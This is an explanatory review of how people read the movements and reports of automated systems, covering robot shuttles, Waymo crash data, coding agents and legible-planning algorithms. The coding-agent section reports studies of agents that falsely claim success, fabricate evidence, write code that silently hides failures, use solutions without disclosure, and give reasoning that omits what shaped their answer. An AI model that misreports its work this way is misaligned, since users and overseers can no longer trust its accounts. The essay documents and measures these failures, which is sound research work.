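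Hannah Pelikan, who studies human-robot interaction at Linköping University, rode self-driving shuttle buses over a long period and filmed them. Pelikan argues that stopping isn't always safe, because showing uncertainty by stopping can create new problems. People may already be making room for the bus, in which case it should go quickly. De Ceunynck and colleagues summarise an earlier paper by Pelikan, which found that shuttles in Linköping often braked suddenly and unnecessarily when a car or cyclist overtook them and pulled in ahead, and that this continued throughout the trial. They also describe a study by Pokorny and colleagues of 83 encounters at a Norwegian T-junction. Shuttles turning right often stopped hard beside cyclists who were going straight on, although none of those stops was needed to prevent a crash, and some cyclists were unsure what the shuttle was going to do.

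De Ceunynck and colleagues filmed two shuttles at five places along a 1.2-kilometre route in Oslo and classified each encounter with a pedestrian or cyclist. The shuttles failed to give way at pedestrian crossings in 26% to 50% of interactions. At the one site where they turned right, they failed to give way to cyclists going straight on in 38% of interactions. These figures don't measure how often people were misled, since some may have correctly predicted that the shuttle wouldn't give way. But such failures make it harder to know what to expect when one of these shuttles approaches a crossing. The researchers found little sign that people learned to exploit the cautious vehicles by walking or riding out in front of them, as some game theorists had predicted, and people's behaviour changed very little over time.

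People can also expect too little of a self-driving bus. In *Will It Yield*, Thellman, Marsja and colleagues (2023) showed people videos of pedestrians and cyclists crossing paths with an automated shuttle and asked whether it would stop safely. The viewers expected it to stop safely in about two thirds of the encounters, and tended to underestimate its ability to yield. Someone who makes this mistake at a kerb waits unnecessarily, which is much less dangerous than the family's mistake. However, the viewers were at no risk, were in no hurry, and knew the question was about stopping.

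Brown, Pelikan and Broth also found the halting problem indoors, in six hours of video of two cleaning robots at a large European airport. In one clip, a couple and a mother with a child are crossing a hall when a robot stops directly in their path. If it had kept going, it would probably have been out of their way. Both groups stop too. After a few seconds they start to walk round the robot on either side, and it moves into the mother and child's new path. She has to pull the child along, almost at a run, to get past.

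In another clip, a robot heads for a small gap between the first and second people in a café queue, and they step apart. The robot stops and wiggles from side to side, and the second person makes even more room. It then turns left and goes round the queue instead, so the third person has to move out of its way. Its approach had looked like a request to get through, but the robot didn't use the space people made for it. Brown and colleagues point out that when pedestrians step aside, they are also signalling that the other party should adjust in turn. In both clips, people adjusted to the robot, and its next move conflicted with what they had done.

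The researchers selected 40 noteworthy episodes, including some that went smoothly, and transcribed 22 shorter clips moment by moment. They consider these representative of what they saw at the airport, but they did not try to measure how often things went wrong.

### Delivery robots

Researchers followed delivery robots on foot through crowded streets for *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026) and found that people consistently had to give way. The robots rarely moved first to avoid anyone. Almost no one stopped to look at them, so most pedestrians may have formed no view of what the robots were doing, except that they were blocking the way.

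The researchers also saw an operator who was monitoring a robot from a distance slip into a shop to avoid being seen by the arriving customer. The customer might have wrongly concluded that the robot had come unattended. Since someone working for the service created that impression by hiding, it may well have been intended.

A delivery robot that has stopped may be waiting for people to pass or may need help. Brown and colleagues cite a study from Tallinn in which passers-by helped robots that were stuck in the snow, where the trouble was presumably easy to see. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025) describes a robot that showed its uncertainty to passers-by in public places. In 15.5 hours of observation, passers-by stepped in to help it 29 times. This shows that strangers will sometimes act on a robot's signal that it is stuck, though the count alone doesn't show how many would have helped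 a robot that just stood there.

### Pedestrians in controlled studies

In an experiment, researchers decide beforehand whether a vehicle will yield, so they know the correct reading of its movement. Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not all explicit cues help communicate*, showed 61 people aged 18 to 27 videos of a car approaching at 50 kilometres an hour on a road without a crossing. The car either kept its speed or began to brake 39 metres away and stopped 4 metres short of the viewer. It came in five versions: with a driver, without one, with a text label identifying it as automated, with the label and a roof sensor, and with the label, the sensor and a display on the front. The display flashed a pedestrian icon if the car was yielding and a vehicle icon if it wasn't.

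The car's movement had by far the most influence on when people decided to cross. The display made the situation clearer to them and led them to decide sooner. The label and the roof sensor had no significant effect on their decisions, although people spent longer looking at them. Written words had good results on the four-legged robot Spot, but they announced the robot's next move, while the label only identified the kind of car.

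Lee, Rhee and colleagues (2020), in *Gentlemen on the Road*, varied how a vehicle braked as 37 people walked over a crossing in virtual reality. The vehicle braked hard and stopped early, braked gently and stopped late, or didn't yield. With a large vehicle, people took an average of 8.5 seconds to cross when it stopped early, 9.7 when it stopped late and 10.6 when it didn't yield. With a medium-sized one, the averages were 9.0, 9.1 and 9.6, and the order was the same for small vehicles. But times within each condition varied by several seconds, so the differences in averages are modest, and a slow crossing could reflect either doubt about the vehicle or ordinary caution.

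The laboratory study closest to the family's experience is *Hacking Nonverbal Communication Between Pedestrians and Vehicles in Virtual Reality* (Schmidt, Terwilliger and colleagues, 2019). In it, 22 people tried to cross a virtual street in front of cars that moved in 15 different ways, some designed to break social conventions. One car stood still 6 metres away, but jerked forward and stopped again whenever the person looked at it or came close to the kerb. Excluding trials designed to prevent crossing, people crossed in front of the car in about 82% of 263 attempts, and four attempts ended in a collision. Participants were told to hurry, though not at the risk of injury, and the virtual cars couldn't hurt them. However, Schmidt and colleagues cite a study on real streets in which most pedestrians crossed in front of a seemingly driverless car even when it had behaved badly as it approached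 them.

In both laboratory studies and street observations, people go mainly by how a vehicle moves, and most are willing to cross in front of one that has slowed or stopped. But a stop was a more reliable sign of yielding in the laboratory than on the street. Participants watched 50 of the video clips by Lyu and colleagues, and in every clip where the car stopped, it was yielding and stayed still for the remaining 11 seconds or so. The family at the kerb also saw a car stand still for 11 seconds, but that car then drove off.

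For the same reason, the display's success may not carry over to real traffic. In the experiment, the pedestrian icon came on as the car began to brake, and it was always accurate. If a real car showed the icon every time it braked for someone, and then moved off because its software had changed the plan, people would step out sooner and with more confidence into the path of a car that was about to move.

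### What crash records can and can't show

Crash records cover far more driving than anyone could film, but they contain very little about what people believed. Understanding AI's article *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviews reports that the robotaxi company Waymo sent to the American road safety regulator between August 2025 and March 2026. It counts 78 crashes of driverless Waymos serious enough to injure someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of these, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

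| What the Waymo was doing when another vehicle hit it from behind | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Standing at a stop sign or traffic light | 24 |
| Moving | 13 |
| Yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle | 6 |
| Stopping for a passenger to get in or out | 4 |
| Standing in a line of cars that a speeding car ran into | 1 |

Probably only some of the 48 drivers expected the Waymo to keep going. Drivers expect cars to stop at signs and red lights, so many of the 24 crashes in the top row were probably due to inattention or speed. Drivers are more likely to have been misled in the six yielding cases, because a driver behind may not see the pedestrian. The journalists also describe two crashes that may have followed phantom braking, in which a car brakes for something that isn't there. In one, the Waymo started to move, then stopped and turned on its hazard lights. A driver who saw it start had good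 reason to think it would continue, but the driver could equally have been looking at a phone, and Waymo's report would be the same.

The proportion is also a poor guide to how easily people can interpret the cars' movements. Drivers rear-end human-driven cars too, and the count has no comparable figure for them. If a car rarely causes crashes, other people will have caused a high share of the crashes it is in, however clear its movements are.

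The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Among crashes that people would normally report to the police, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same places, and 81% fewer that caused injury. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher.

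Any confusion the cars' movements cause, then, hasn't led to enough crashes to cancel out their other advantages, but it could still be common. Most of the misunderstandings researchers have filmed ended in a delay, a stare or a quick step backwards, and neither set of figures would include the family's encounter.

A search of news from the second half of 2026 found no crash in which an investigator had established that someone misread a driverless car's movement. A July crash in Miami Beach is a possible case. According to Waymo's account, reprinted in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, a car pulled out from the opposite kerb and the Waymo slowed to a stop. The other car began a U-turn and hit a cyclist, who went to hospital with serious injuries. The driver may have taken the Waymo's stop as an offer of room to turn. But Waymo's account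 doesn't cover what the driver thought, and failing to notice the cyclist would be enough to explain the crash.

News reports from that autumn better document the opposite mistake, in which cars misread people. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that Waymo recalled its robotaxis for a software update in November 2026, partly because of trouble at intersections where people were directing traffic by hand. Both mistakes can occur in the same encounter, as they did at the kerb, where the software missed the wave and the family misread the stop.

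Near misses would be more informative than crashes, but the public mostly learns of them through complaints and videos. SFist's *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (2026) summarises a CNN investigation that reviewed hundreds of incidents, including residents' accounts of close calls in San Francisco with pedestrians, schoolchildren and wheelchair users. Waymo replied that such incidents are a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. A bill in Arizona would have made companies tell regulators about near misses, but it did not pass. Even with such a law, regulators would need to ask the pedestrian what the car had seemed about to do to learn whether it had misled them.

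## What the visible actions of software agents lead users to believe

A bystander at the kerb can watch the whole car, but someone who asks a coding agent (a program that edits files, runs commands and reports back) to repair a website usually sees only traces of the work, such as a list of opened files, some lines of reasoning, a pause and a message that the job is finished. The user infers from these what the agent did, much as an onlooker infers where a robot is going.

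Because software agents use words as well as actions, they can mislead in both the ways Steffi did. An agent that reports "Done" when part of the job is missing may itself be mistaken, as Steffi was when she thought there was no talk on Friday. An agent that correctly reports that all the tests pass can still mislead a user who assumes the tests cover the whole program, as Steffi misled Paul with a true sentence about Lewis.

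### Finished work

People generally assume that a colleague who hands back a piece of work has finished it and looked it over. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, tested how far agents' reports deserve the same trust. They checked the claims in 435 reports from real conversations between developers and agents against the record of what the agent had done up to that point. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim was false or went beyond what the record supported.

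The researchers also sorted 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent merged some changes, ran 225 tests successfully, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded to the main copy of the project, and the proposal that the user wanted updated drew on a contributor's copy, so the proposal hadn't changed. In another, an agent raised a service's default limit from 100 search results to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything. But the search page still requested 100 at a time, which overrode the new default. The merge, the tests and the new default were all real, so a user who looked for signs of work would have found them.

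Dealing with a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, although the median time was under six minutes. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang et al., 2026) found that inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of the problems developers raised with agents. The data include only problems that developers objected to, and the growth may partly reflect changes in who was using which tools over the period.

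Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 test conversations between AI agents and simulated customers. An agent might tell a customer that a $686 refund had gone through when the airline's database had no record of one. When agents failed, they claimed success in 45% of conversations about airlines and 47% of those about shops, but only 3% of those about telephone service, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. That suggests checking reduces false claims, though Advani notes that one such setting isn't enough to establish the cause.

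*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,184 failed runs by coding agents using models from 2025. In 26% of them, the agent claimed success and backed the claim with made-up evidence. This usually began at or after the point from which the run never recovered. Some of these cases may not count as unintended, depending on how one judges a program's intentions.

Developers measure how often a model's final report contradicts what it did, and publish some of the results in system cards, which are reports on how they tested a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 shows such contradictions in 0.59% of training episodes for the older Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1, on a shared set of tasks.

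| Source | What counted as a false report | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Any claim that was false or went beyond the record | 37% of sampled reports |
| Zhao and colleagues | Success claimed on made-up evidence | 26% of failed runs |
| Advani, airlines and shops | A claim to have done something that hadn't happened | 45% and 47% of failures |
| Advani, telephone service | The same | 3% of failures |
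| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | A clear contradiction between report and actions | 0.18% of training episodes |

The figures in the top and bottom rows don't conflict, because Anthropic's classifier flags only clear-cut cases. It would probably miss an agent that ran a narrow test and announced that the whole program worked. None of the rows shows how many reports of success are false, which is what a user most wants to know. We can estimate this from Advani's totals. If every agent that succeeded also claimed success, about 11% of such claims were false for airlines, 12% for shops and under 1% for telephone service.

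Recent models seem to be better at admitting failure. For its June 2026 system card, Anthropic asked models to summarize records of coding work that contained failing tests or missing features. The researchers had picked records in which the original model went on to mislead the user. Earlier Claude models left out the failures more than half the time. Opus 4.8 did so much less often, and Mythos 5 did so only slightly more often than Opus 4.8. In its May card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic had also found that the model was much less likely than its predecessors to leave flawed code unreported. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a test in which agents keep building on their own code, two Claude models mentioned gaps in 68% and 52% of the steps they failed, while no other model did so in more than 37%.

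Many of the remaining false reports look like honest mistakes, because agents tend to stop when their own tests pass. *FeatureArc* (2026) compared those tests with hidden ones that checked what the user had asked for. Of the project stages that passed the agent's own tests, 28.7% failed the hidden ones when the previous stage had succeeded, and 75.5% did when it had failed. Agents rarely noticed the earlier error. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten agents chains of 20 requests and found that a request failed about twice as often when it built on an undetected mistake. So if a user accepts "Done" without checking, the next request may fail, and the cause will be harder to find.

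Anthropic also describes borderline cases of unintentional misleading, in which Mythos 5.1 left a caveat out of its reply even though readings of its internal activity suggested that it thought the caveat mattered.

### A program that hides its own failure

A coding agent can also write a program that goes on misleading people long after the agent has finished. Suppose a shop owner wants a program that converts the week's sales from euros to dollars at the current exchange rate. The agent writes a function that requests the rate from a bank's website. During testing, the website refuses the connection because it needs a password. The agent catches the error and substitutes a typical rate:

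```
def get_rate():
    try:
        return fetch_rate_from_bank()
    except Exception:
        return 1.10
```

If the request fails for any reason, the program uses the last line and carries on. The agent then writes a test that converts 100 euros and checks that the answer is a positive number of dollars. The test passes, and the agent reports that currency conversion is working and all tests pass. The shop owner concludes that the program looks up the current rate, which it has never managed to do. If the real rate is 1.20, the program shows sales of €10,000 as $11,000 instead of $12,000, with no error message.

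The owner learned nothing from the test, as Bayes' rule shows. Suppose the owner is 70% sure beforehand that the program can fetch the rate, and assumes a program that can't fetch it would pass only one time in ten. On that assumption, a pass should raise the owner's confidence to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1), or about 96%. But with the substitute rate in place, a program that can't reach the bank passes every time, so the correct figure is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 1), which is still 70%.

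The agent could have left out the substitute rate, so that the program stopped and reported that it couldn't reach the bank. If the shop needs a figure even when the bank's website is down, the program could print "estimated at a fixed rate of 1.10" beside the total. The agent could also have written a test that blocks the connection and checks that the program reports a problem. The code above would have failed that test. Whatever the code did, the agent could have begun its report by saying that the program has not yet fetched a live rate because the bank's website needs a password.

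Code like this seems to be fairly common. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026) gives the example of a function that returns the status "ok" whether or not it has saved the data. Parris built a scanner for code that hides failures or weakens safeguards. It found 0.435 serious problems per file in 955 files attributed to AI, and 0.242 per file in 955 written by people. Parris suspects that training on human approval encourages the habit, since a program that crashes makes a worse impression than one that carries on. The comparison can't establish this explanation, and some of the flagged code may be reasonable, because programs sometimes should keep running after an error.

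Anthropic tested how its models handle a similar flaw in code that someone else wrote. In one case, a script calculated the average age of 42 users but counted two missing ages as zero, which lowered the average from 37.0 to 35.24. Opus 4.8 corrected this, told the user and explained how to undo the change. Mythos 5 left the zeros in, but told the user they skewed the results and offered a one-line correction. But it called the zeros a "convention", which could suggest that someone had chosen to count missing ages that way.

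### Files opened and searches run

An agent's activity log may show that it opened a sales file, but not whether its answer draws on the figures in the file. A user who sees the log is likely to think that it does. In the runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, visible signs of error were about as common in successful runs (74%) as in failed ones (72%). The agent responded to at least one such sign in 92% of the successful runs, but did so before it was too late in only 37% of the failed runs. In about 15% of the failures, the decisive mistake was to ignore or forget an explicit requirement in the instructions.

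Agents can also misread what they see. One agent tried to move into a project's folder before building a website there. The command failed without producing any message, so the agent assumed it had worked and wrote the whole website in the wrong place. The first error message appeared 17 steps after the run had passed the point of recovery. Until then, anyone watching would have seen one page after another appear, just as if everything were going well.

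Running a search also makes an agent seem thorough. Anthropic describes a test in which the user asked Mythos 5 to search a collection of papers exhaustively and take its time. The model ran one search and reported that there were no relevant papers. A user would naturally assume it had searched thoroughly and found nothing.

Sometimes an agent reports a result without having opened a file or run a search. The same system card covers 500 requests to run code, read a file or query a database when the model had no tool for doing so. Mythos 5 avoided inventing a result 87% of the time and Opus 4.8 95%. Anthropic had chosen requests that an earlier model got wrong, so the rates in everyday use are probably higher. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) found that when agents couldn't complete a task, they often switched to another source of information without saying so. Several models created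 a file and presented it as one they had downloaded. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) describes an agent that repeatedly claimed to have undone an unauthorised change when it hadn't.

Users can also make the opposite mistake and not realise that the agent relied on a source. Anthropic set coding tasks in which the project's files already contained the solution, for instance in a newer version of the same software. Mythos 5.1 used the solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time, although the sample was small. The solution may work, but a user who thinks the agent devised it will expect too much of the agent when there is nothing to copy.

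### Reasoning on display

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can easily take this as an account of how the model reached its answer. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested whether this reasoning reveals what influenced the answer. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. If a model switched to that answer when it saw the hint, the hint had evidently influenced it. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

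Researchers have since tried to compare a model's written reasoning with its internal activity. Anthropic used a tool that turns this activity into short English descriptions. In some cases, Mythos 5.1 wrote at length about whether to take a harmful action, while the descriptions suggested that it had already decided to. In a case from the June card, Mythos 5 copied from a reference solution and explained its choice of a name partly by calling the name "reasonably concise". Its final report didn't mention the solution or where it had found it. Anthropic warns that the descriptions can contain fabrications. It also used the tool mostly on transcripts that other checks had already flagged, so these cases don't show how common the mismatch is. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.8's written reasoning reflected its later behaviour well.

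However, written reasoning is more than a display. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) let models reason for a while, then questioned separate copies that shared that opening stretch of reasoning. They found that the models' apparent beliefs changed meaningfully as the reasoning went on.

Their main aim was to test whether it is useful to attribute beliefs to a model at all. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: deciding whether to test patients for kidney disease, working out who was the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked for 16 different judgments or decisions. From some of a model's answers they estimated a single number, *z*, for how strongly it believed that, say, a patient had the disease. They then used *z* to predict its other answers. For a yes-or-no decision,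 the rule was

log-odds of "yes" = *a* + *b* × log-odds of *z*

where *a* reflects how readily the model says yes to that question and *b* how much its belief matters. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For less capable models they were much worse.

A user who thinks of a capable model as having an opinion on such a question can therefore predict fairly well what else the model will say about it. The opinion may still be wrong, as when an agent consistently "believes" that its program works but it doesn't. The experiment also covered separate answers to direct questions, which are easier to compare than the many actions an agent takes on a long job.

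What an agent mentions can be much less informative. Zhang, Febbo and Saini (2026), in *Language–Action Decoupling*, simulated a trading firm in which an AI manager reviewed two AI traders and divided 2.0 units of money between them. When the founder's instructions attached consequences to performance, the average gap between the traders' shares rose from 0.55 to 0.85. Yet only 0.3% of the manager's messages explicitly threatened to take money away. Someone reading the messages for signs of pressure could easily have missed the change.

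Praise was also a weak guide to what the manager did with a trader's money. When a review had a clear tone and came with a change in money, the manager praised 96% of the traders whose money it increased and 73% of those whose money it cut. Criticism was rarer but more informative, since 24 of 29 critical reviews came with a cut. Zhang and colleagues call the danger "understatement rather than deception". They tested only one model, Llama 3.3, and detected threats and praise with a list of phrases that they hadn't checked against human judgments. The rise in the gap also depended heavily on one of the five levels of pressure. Since Smolin and Wilder found weaker models less predictable, a manager running on a newer model might behave differently.

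### Pauses and long runs

A chatbot that pauses before answering a difficult question may be waiting for a busy server, whereas a person who does so is usually thinking. The moving dots that suggest typing may appear whatever the cause of the pause. *The Labor Illusion* (Buell and Norton, 2011) found that people sometimes preferred a website that made them wait while showing its search in progress to one that gave identical results at once. They credited the slower site with more effort. *Faster Is Not Always Better* (Gnewuch and colleagues, 2018) found that people rated a chatbot as more humanlike, and were more satisfied with it, when it delayed its replies. The researchers added these delays on purpose, but users who can't see the cause of a pause might well react the same way to an accidental one.

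A long run by a coding agent can lead users to believe that it worked carefully. In *Multi-step SWE*, session length did not distinguish work that passed from work that failed. Agents didn't usually fail because they ran out of time. For six of the models, the typical failed step ended with 77 to 93 minutes left.

Agents also keep checking and repairing after a run has gone wrong, which looks like diligence to a user watching the screen. Zhao and colleagues found that only 18% of failed runs ended soon after the point of no recovery. In another 28%, the agent mostly ran checks that could no longer affect the outcome, and in 24% it kept repairing the wrong problem, typically for 21 more steps.

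AI systems that judge other agents' work make a similar mistake. When Advani gave them only a list of an agent's actions, they tended to treat a longer, more complicated list as a sign of success. Longer reasoning didn't guarantee honest reports. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model built to reason at length, had the highest rate of false success in the customer-service tests, at 79% of its failures.

An accurate status message would be more useful than a pause or a row of dots. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) describes a way to test such messages. The agent must end each message with a label showing whether it is still gathering information, ready to act, partly finished or done. The researchers then replay the conversation in a fresh copy of the system and work out the correct label from what has changed, without looking at the agent's label.

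### From hard tasks to easier ones

Someone who can solve differential equations can almost certainly do long division, so people who see a model solve differential equations will expect it to do long division too. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected people's judgments about what a model's answer to one question implied about its answer to another. These judgments followed a predictable pattern, but models' abilities did not always match it. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse on the tasks people chose to give them. This can happen because people give few important tasks to a model that often fails, but may give a more impressive model tasks it can't do.

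In the experiments in *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024), people judged how hard a task was for an AI by how hard it would be for a person. They therefore concluded too much from its successes on tasks people find hard and from its failures on tasks people find easy. The second error can lead someone to give up on a useful tool after one silly mistake.

Recent models can answer obscure questions correctly and still fail at tasks that people find easy. In tests, Mythos 5 gave more correct answers to factual questions than earlier Claude models, partly because it attempted more of them. The same tendency to answer made it worse at handling requests that referred to a missing attachment, which it did properly 82% of the time, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Any office assistant would notice that an attachment was missing, so a user who has just seen the model answer obscure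 questions correctly has little reason to check whether it noticed too.

Advani found that agents were more likely to claim success after failing an easier task than after failing a harder one, because they had barely looked into the easier task before stopping. Users probably check easy work least, especially after an agent has done well on something harder.

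## Planning methods that take the observer into account

Suppose the robot fetching cup A knows that the observer can't see the spill. Both routes around the spill have a path cost of 12, so a planner that minimizes only path cost could choose either. But if the far-side route mirrors the one through Q, the observer will give A a probability of about 97% at the far-side turn, compared with 12% at Q. A planner that calculates both probabilities beforehand can avoid the false impression without increasing the path cost. This requires an observer model, the robot's internal estimate of what an observer will conclude from its actions.

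### Adjusting a path step by step

Usually clarity does cost something, and the planner has to look for a good compromise. Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Generating Legible Motion*, built a planner that tries to raise a path's legibility score. The program treats a movement as a string of points and starts from the cheapest path, the one people would expect. It works out which small shift of each point would raise the score fastest, moves the whole path a little that way, and repeats:

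new path = old path + (1/η) × M⁻¹ × (gradient of the legibility score)

The gradient gives the direction and steepness of improvement at each point. A larger η makes the steps smaller, and M⁻¹ spreads each change along the path so that the path bends smoothly.

With two goals and a cost based on squared speed, the gradient always points from the other goal towards the true one, so a reach for the right-hand object bulges to the right. The method can get stuck on a path that no small change improves, even though a very different path would score higher. In one of Dragan and Srinivasa's examples, it also moved the path much nearer to an obstacle than people would expect, because this made the goal clearer. A designer who wants a safe clearance has to specify it separately.

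### A limit on exaggeration

With this cost function, the score alone doesn't limit exaggeration, so Dragan and Srinivasa let the program consider only paths below a maximum cost. They called these paths a "trust region", since they trusted the observer model only there. The program adjusts the path as before until its cost reaches the limit, then removes from each adjustment whatever would raise the cost further, so the path can still change shape.

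The example of the two cups shows why a modest limit gives up little. Suppose the floor is dry and the robot goes straight for its first 4 units, then turns and heads directly to A.

| First 4 units | Observer's belief in A at the turn | Extra distance for the whole trip |
|---|---|---|
| Straight at A | 88% | 0 |
| 20 degrees wide of A | 95% | 0.4 |
| 40 degrees wide | 97% | 1.4 |
| 60 degrees wide | 96% | 2.7 |

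If the whole trip is limited to 10.5 units, the robot can start about 23 degrees wide, which already raises the observer's belief to 96%. Because only distance counts in this example, going wider eventually stops raising the belief. With the squared-speed cost, the belief would keep rising slowly as the robot swung further out.

To find out when raising the cost limit stops helping real observers, Dragan and Srinivasa made seven videos of a dot heading for one of two goals. One showed the lowest-cost path, and the others showed paths planned with cost limits from 10 to 320. Each viewer watched one video and stopped it when they felt sure of the goal. In the 297 usable responses, every path with a limit of 20 or more was clearly more legible than the lowest-cost path, and the average score was highest at 40. The researchers had expected legibility to fall at very high limits, but it didn't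 fall significantly. At 320, though, people either guessed almost at once or waited until the end, which suggested that the middle of the movement confused them.

They therefore showed the first half of three of the paths to another 90 people and asked everyone at the same moment. Confidence and accuracy were now higher with a limit of 40 than with the most efficient path or a limit of 320. In this test, viewers of the most exaggerated path tended to think the dot was going to neither goal.

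A limit of 40 suits a dot on a screen, and a designer would have to find a different one for each robot and task. Dragan and Srinivasa also ran the program on an arm with seven joints, but pointed out that nobody really knew what people expect of such an arm. The limit keeps the robot away from movements that the observer model can't handle, but it doesn't correct the model. More recent work has looked for finer control over how clear a movement is. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) criticises earlier learned methods for producing only a single, maximally legible path.

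### Plans made of separate steps

Many robots and most software agents follow plans made of separate actions, such as picking up a parcel, taking the lift and opening a door. Persiani and Hellström, in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, found a way to make such plans legible without writing a new planner. An existing planner first generates up to 200 different plans that reach the goal. The program translates each plan into what the observer would see, and calculates after every step how probable the observer would find each goal. This depends on a ratio:

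rationality = cost of the best plan for the goal / cost of the best plan for it that includes the observed actions

Like the fraction for robot paths, this ratio falls as the actions waste more effort, and goals with a higher ratio are more probable. The program averages each plan's legibility over all its steps, subtracts a penalty for length, and picks the plan with the highest score.

The translation matters because the robot and the observer may have different information. In Persiani and Hellström's example, a scout robot searches a building full of toxic gas while a commander outside follows it on a map. The robot has detected obstacles that aren't on the map. Its legible plan crosses some of them to stay away from rooms it isn't going to, which makes the plan less efficient. The robot has to evaluate its plan using the commander's map, just as the robot at the spill has to model the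 floor as the observer sees it.

The researchers tested the method on nine standard planning problems, with ten versions of each and four possible goals. In a problem about stacking blocks, with no penalty for length, the chosen plans were 2.4 times as legible as the shortest ones but 6.2 times as long. Repeating loops of actions can raise some plans' scores indefinitely, much like an arm swinging out further and further. With a small penalty for length, the block-stacking plans were 1.2 times as legible as the shortest ones and 2.5 times as long. With the same penalty, plans in a delivery problem were 1.4 times as legible and only 17% longer. In a problem about detecting intruders, no plan was clearer than the shortest one when the observer saw every action.

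These scores come from the program's own observer model, and Persiani and Hellström left testing with people for later work. Dragan describes a related idea, which is to choose plans whose first few steps make the rest easy to predict, even if the whole plan is slightly longer. User studies suggested that people found it easier to coordinate with robots that planned this way.

### Rewarding an agent for being understood

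Engineers often describe a choice with uncertain results as a Markov decision process. This is a list of situations, the actions available in each, the probabilities of what each action leads to, and a reward for each step. A planner then looks for the way of acting that earns the most reward on average. Miura and Zilberstein, in *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity*, extended this to an observer-aware Markov decision process by adding three things:

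- a list of what the observer thinks might be true of the agent, such as its possible goals or abilities
- a rule for what the observer will believe after any sequence of events
- a reward that can depend on this belief

An agent can then earn reward for being understood as well as for getting the job done. In Miura and Zilberstein (2024), in *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication*, the reward is a weighted sum:

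reward = λ × reward for the task + (1 − λ) × reward for the observer's belief

With λ = 1, the agent ignores observers altogether.

The same framework covers several impressions that observers form. If an observer isn't sure that a robot can handle an oddly shaped block, a robot that earns reward for seeming capable will pick the block up and put it down again, and may keep doing so if nothing restrains it. Miura and Zilberstein therefore let the modeled observer also consider that the agent is acting at random, and took away reward when this seemed likely. In their maze, an agent with this penalty made a smaller detour. This method models the observer's suspicion that something is wrong, whereas Dragan and Srinivasa's limit only rules out strange paths.

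In the 2024 paper, the agent can also send messages, which carry a penalty. One example is a robot that sorts rubbish with an unreliable arm. Someone who sees a nappy land in the compost can't tell whether the arm slipped or the robot thinks nappies belong there. If the robot has announced the intended bin, the observer knows which mistake it was. The planner decides whether avoiding the confusion is worth the penalty.

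Miura and Zilberstein simulated a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian at a crossing. A car trying to save time might arrive fast and brake late. When the researchers rewarded the car for making it clear that it had noticed the pedestrian, it began braking immediately and stopped. But the simulated pedestrian kept walking whatever the car did. The family at the kerb, by contrast, waved, waited for an answer and stepped out when they thought they had one. A model with a passive observer can't represent that exchange, so it offers little help with the moment when the car moved off.

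The method is also slow. The reward depends on everything the observer has seen, so the planner has to track whole histories rather than just the current situation. Miura and Zilberstein proved that the general problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that nobody knows how to solve it quickly in every case. An exact method couldn't solve some of their small examples within an hour and two gigabytes of memory, although sampling possible futures gave good approximate answers. *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs* (Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein, 2024) has since introduced approximate methods with theoretical guarantees.

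The original framework assumes that the observer sees everything the agent does. Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025) dropped this assumption in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*. Their agent tracks what the observer has seen and can choose a route that brings the agent into view at a useful moment. This requires the agent to know what the observer has seen, which is easier with a fixed camera than with a person who may be looking elsewhere.

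### Showing a user what the robot has understood

Someone who steers a robot arm with a joystick may get help from a program that guesses which object they want. If a tissue and a cup lie in almost the same direction, an efficient movement towards one looks like a movement towards the other. The user can't tell whether the robot has guessed correctly, so they keep steering even when the robot could finish alone. *Legible Shared Autonomy* describes a robot that has no goal of its own and moves to reveal its guess about the user's goal.

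The program considers a range of directions around the direct line to the object it thinks the user wants, and chooses the step that maximises

λ × L + Q

Q is the remaining distance to that object with a minus sign, so it rewards progress. L measures how clearly the step suggests that object:

L = log P(step | inferred goal) − log P(step | most likely other goal)

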